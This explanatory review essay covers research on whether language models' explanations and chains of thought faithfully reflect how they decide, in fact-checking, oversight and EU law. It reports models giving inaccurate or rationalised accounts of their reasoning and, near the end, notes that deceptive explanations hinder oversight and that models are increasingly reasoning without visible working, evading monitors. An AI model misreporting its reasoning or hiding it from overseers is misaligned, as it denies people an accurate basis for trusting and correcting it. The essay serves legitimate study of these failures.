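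Rastogi's smaller study, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), tests stated reasons more directly. Rastogi asked open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to choose among several people or films and name a fact missing from a rejected option's profile. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact. When a complaint was accurate, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two showed no clear difference for the rejected option. The stated reason seems to affect the choice sometimes, at least in models of this size.

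### Chains of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can ask whether the answer depends on it, as well as whether it describes how the model decided. An answer can depend on a chain of thought that describes the decision badly.

Many tests of whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought alter that text. Researchers cut the chain of thought short, replace it with dots, reword its beginning or insert a mistake. If a model has written that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, they might change the 6 to an 8. A model that still answers 6 has apparently not relied on that line. But Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this assumes the model needs the written reasoning, when it may be able to answer from the question alone. If researchers reword the text without changing its meaning, the answer should stay the same.

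In another measure, researchers adjust the model's parameters so that it unlearns the content of one reasoning step, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the step reflected knowledge that the model used. This tests the model's internal workings more directly, but it can only test knowledge stated in the chain of thought.

These measures often disagree with the hint test, in which a chain of thought fails if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava applied the unlearning measure to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of those they could evaluate contained a step that was faithful by that measure.

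They also took chains of thought written under the influence of a hint and placed them after the same question without the hint. When the hint was about a professor's opinion, the hinted answer became more likely in all three small models, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that such texts are not just after-the-fact rationalisations. That is fair, but it should give little reassurance to someone reading the reasoning to find out what influenced the model, because the text passes on the hint's influence without showing where it came from.

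A correct answer is not reliable evidence that the model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness across several models and datasets and found no consistent link with whether the answer was right. Unfaithfulness at the final answer, however, rose with the model's uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

### Training on one measure and checking the others

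If all these measures captured the same quality, training a model to score better on one should improve its scores on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, which Atanasova co-wrote, tests this with a method called FaithMATE. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure and picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best or to prefer it to the worst, and scored the trained model on all the measures.

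They did this for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science (OpenBookQA) and one about logic (LogiQA). The six measures were the four ways of altering the text, the unlearning measure and CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank devised, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Training on it required too much computation, so the researchers used it only for scoring.

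Training a model on one way of altering the text improved its results on another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. About 36 of 72 would improve by chance if training had no effect on the other measures, so the measures seem to have something in common, but not much. In the clearest conflict, training a model to react to inserted mistakes made it less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it had become more sensitive to any change in the text.

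The unlearning measure was a better training target. Training on it improved the text-based measures, including CC-SHAP, in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on a text-based measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, though by widely varying amounts. These counts include improvements of any size, and the average gain was only 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training, on measures whose maximum is 1.

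The researchers conclude that the faithfulness of a chain of thought is not a single objective. Their results would also fit if faithfulness were a single quality that every available measure captures badly, and they acknowledge that no gold standard exists to show which interpretation is right. Even the unlearning measure doesn't suit every task. In mathematics and code, making a model forget a number or an operator in one step can disrupt the same operation everywhere else.

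## Improving explanations and relying on them in fact-checking and oversight

In her talk, Atanasova recommends keeping models' explanations and being more open about their limitations. She has also worked on two ways of making written explanations more faithful. One changes the model itself, and the other asks an existing model to revise its explanation.

### Building highlights into the model

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, which Atanasova co-wrote, use highlights to steer the explanation. Their method, G-Tex, has five steps:

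1. Train a model to answer the questions in a dataset, without explanations.
2. Use its attention weights to score single words, word pairs or phrase pairs in each input.
3. Turn the highlights into a graph by drawing lines between the highlighted words.
4. Add a graph neural network to the part of the model that reads the input. This layer mixes the numbers that represent each word with those of the words connected to it.
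5. Train the combined model to produce an answer and an explanation together.

For instance, if a line connects "ragged" and "disheveled", the numbers for each word will carry some information about the other, which should make the model more likely to mention both.

The researchers applied the counterfactual test to two older models, T5-large and BART-large, and reported an improvement of "up to 12.18%". This figure is in percentage points and comes from BART on ComVE, where the share of all cases that failed fell from 70.50% to 58.32%.

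That share can fall because explanations mention the inserted words more often, or because the insertions change fewer answers. Among cases where the answer changed, the rate at which explanations failed to mention the inserted words fell only from 91.09% to 87.91%. Dividing the overall share by this rate shows that insertions changed the answer in about 77% of cases before and 66% after. So roughly four fifths of the improvement came from insertions changing fewer answers, and one fifth from explanations mentioning the inserted words more often.

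The results on e-SNLI are more convincing. With phrase pairs, T5's failure rate among cases where the answer changed fell from 47.70% to 33.25%. Simply adding the important words to the input lowered it only to 42.86%. On ComVE, however, word pairs and phrase pairs raised the share of all cases in which T5 failed from 68.96% to over 76%.

Atanasova overstates what G-Tex does by presenting it as a way to build systems that "can't easily lie". The graph influences the explanation, but the model can still leave out a highlighted word or give a false reason. The highlights are also based on the model from step 1, and the training in step 5 may change which words matter. The method needs a model with a separate component for reading the input, which most current chatbots don't have.

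### Asking the model to revise its explanation

Wang and Atanasova's method requires no extra training. The model answers a question and explains its answer, then gets feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, for up to three rounds. The feedback is either the model's own critique or a list of the five most important words in the input. The researchers chose these words by asking the model, using its attention weights or using integrated gradients.

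They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 cases each from e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. GPT-4o wrote 20 versions of every case, each with an added adjective or adverb. The table shows the average share of explanations that did not mention the added word, counting only cases where the word changed the answer.

| Explanation | Average unfaithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.81% |
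| Most typical of 20 sampled explanations | 49.74% |
| Revised using the model's own critique | 47.58% |
| Revised using words the model listed | 37.23% |
| Revised using words from integrated gradients | 36.30% |
| Revised using words from attention | 36.02% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Individual rates varied widely around the averages. For the attention version, they ranged from 18.21% for Falcon on e-SNLI to 60.37% for Llama on ComVE.

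In her talk, Atanasova concludes from the 36% that "more than 1 in 3 explanations are misleading". The result doesn't support this, because it leaves out every case where the answer stayed the same, and the test can't show whether the explanations in those cases are misleading. The true share could be higher or lower.

The feedback can also give the model the word that the test checks for, if the inserted word is one of the five listed. This is fair, because the scoring method doesn't use information about which word the researchers inserted, and a highlight that finds the cause is useful. But luck could explain part of the gain. In a 20-word input, five words picked at random would include the inserted one a quarter of the time. If the model mentioned every word on such a list, the average rate would fall from 54.81% to about 41%. The main results don't include a comparison with random words,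 which would show how much the choice of words matters.

Failure rates also fell as explanations grew longer, although the word lists lowered them more than the critiques did and added less text. Siegel and colleagues' correlation score would be a useful check here because it doesn't reward explanations for mentioning words indiscriminately.

The best version relies on attention. Both attention and integrated gradients did poorly when Sun and colleagues tested whether highlights show if an answer came from a passage or from the model's memory. The two sets of results are compatible, since finding an influential word in a sentence or two is a different task. But they give little reason to expect the same improvement in a fact-checking model that reads long documents.

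Wang and Atanasova justify self-revision by arguing that the model is in the best position to judge its explanation because only it has access to its internal reasoning. But Atanasova herself warns that models "confabulate", and the model that added 36 and 59 showed that a model can't always report a computation it has access to. The results don't support the premise either. The model's own critique uses its judgement most directly, yet it did only about two points better than picking the most typical of 20 explanations.

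The models' own lists are better evidence of self-knowledge, because they worked almost as well as attention. But another model might have chosen the same words just by reading the question and the answer. Mayne and colleagues tested a similar possibility by swapping explanations between model families. Swapping word lists in the same way would show whether a model's own list works better than one from another model.

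### Explaining verdicts on claims

Atanasova's earlier work on fact-checking shows how researchers judged explanations before they had such tests. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The articles averaged 904 words, and each came with a justification of the verdict, about 89 words long. The researchers trained a small model to pick the four sentences of an article that came closest to the journalists' justification. A joint version also learned to predict the verdict, on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

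Joint training raised the verdict score slightly, from 0.313 to 0.323 out of 1. The chosen sentences overlapped a little less with the journalists' justifications, but three annotators who ranked the explanations for 40 claims preferred them on average. The joint model's average rank was 1.90, compared with 2.03 for the separate model (lower is better), though the annotators often disagreed. In another task, two annotators read an explanation and judged whether the claim was true. Both gave the correct verdict in 30.0% of cases with the joint model's explanations, 23.7% with the separate model's and 40.3% with the journalists' own.

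None of this measured faithfulness. The annotation task treated PolitiFact's verdict as correct, so an explanation could do well by supporting that verdict even if the model had reached a different one. One result did hint at a gap between plausible and faithful explanations. A model trained to predict verdicts from only the sentences closest to the journalists' justifications scored 0.300, slightly below the 0.313 for whole articles, so those sentences apparently left out information that helped predict the verdict.

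A model can also reach a verdict that its evidence doesn't support. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) took claims that three models had all judged correctly and removed part of the evidence. One claim was that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. One sentence of the evidence named the band as Pink Floyd, and another gave its founding year, 1965. Without the second sentence, a model should answer that it doesn't have enough information.

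Human annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 of the 1,000 cases where all three models still treated it as sufficient. When all three models treated the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. Agreement between the three models was therefore weak evidence that a verdict had enough support, although 43% is not their overall error rate because the researchers selected equal numbers of cases for each outcome.

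The models detected 63% of the important omissions when the evidence was missing a date, but only 21% when it was missing an adverb. For example, if the word "heavily" is removed from the evidence, it no longer supports the claim that a writer had "heavily revised" a screenplay.

Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on facts learned in training. If so, an explanation that attributed a prediction to the remaining evidence would be unfaithful, even if it summarised that evidence accurately. Training on incomplete evidence helped. It raised the score of BERT, one of the three models, from 58.15 to 74.98 out of 100 on HoVer, a dataset of claims that take several Wikipedia articles to check.

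These models are now old, but the problem remains. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC competition for automated fact-checking scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) adds that what researchers can conclude a model has learned depends on how they constructed the insufficient evidence. For example, a model that detects a deleted year may not detect that its search missed a relevant document.

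### What people rely on when they check a verdict

If the evidence is available, readers can check a verdict without knowing how the model reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this. Atanasova was not a co-author, but two of the co-authors, Sun and Augenstein, often work with her.

The researchers showed 208 people eight claims each, with a model's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

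Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. The explanation figure includes the group that saw only the restated verdict, and was about 60% in the two groups with real explanations. Participants accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

But people read less when they were given real explanations. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the system more also tended to use explanations more and evidence less, though both correlations were small. This fits Atanasova's worry that a convincing explanation can replace checking, but in this study the reduced reading did not lead people to accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

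The conditions were favourable because the documents were one click away, participants knew to treat them as reasonably reliable, and the researchers had edited the explanations for consistency. In earlier studies where people had to follow links, few did. Warren and colleagues also warn that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, especially when documents are longer or more complex.

The lesson for newsrooms is to put the evidence next to the verdict. That helps an editor judge one claim, but it doesn't show whether the model used the evidence or will handle the next claim properly. To decide whether to trust the system on hundreds of claims, an editor still needs to know what drives its verdicts.

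### Explanations in oversight

Atanasova argues for faithful explanations in oversight because users need an accurate understanding of a model to trust it the right amount, and auditors need one to hold its developers and users accountable. She adds that developers can't easily fix a bug if the explanation points to the wrong cause. In her loan example, a developer who believed the explanation would look for a fault in how the model handles debt and leave the postcode in place.

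She adds that deception is hard to catch if the explanations are themselves deceptive. This is a good reason to test explanations, but it also limits how much better explanations can help. A model that misleads its users may also mislead them when asked to explain itself, so overseers can't rely on its account alone. They can also change the input and see how the answer changes, a test that doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

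Overseers may also have less reasoning to read. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

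Atanasova calls for standard benchmarks of faithfulness, studies of how unfaithful explanations affect real decisions, and rules that distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. A shared benchmark would make results easier to compare, since existing studies use different models, insertions and ways of counting. But it would have to report several scores, because current measures often disagree. Sun makes the related point that methods for improving explanations depend on particular tests, so they don't guarantee that the explanations match the model's internal computation.

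The user studies she wants are still missing, at least in fact-checking. Warren and colleagues varied the type of explanation but not its faithfulness. A study could show all participants the same verdicts and evidence, but give half of them explanations that leave out a known cause of the verdict. It could then ask both groups to predict the model's verdicts on new claims.

### The legal duty to explain

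Atanasova notes in her talk that the EU's AI Act requires transparency for high-risk uses of AI, and she warns that unfaithful explanations can violate regulations. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). It also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them, and the organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). Assessing creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, so these rules cover cases like the loan example. A newsroom's fact-checking tool would probably not count as high-risk.

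The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time.

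Neither article mentions faithfulness or sets a test for it, so the Act doesn't yet draw the distinction that Atanasova wants. An explanation that cited debt and left out the postcode would arguably fail to give the main elements of the decision. But a regulator would first have to show that the postcode mattered, for example by changing only the postcode and running the system again.
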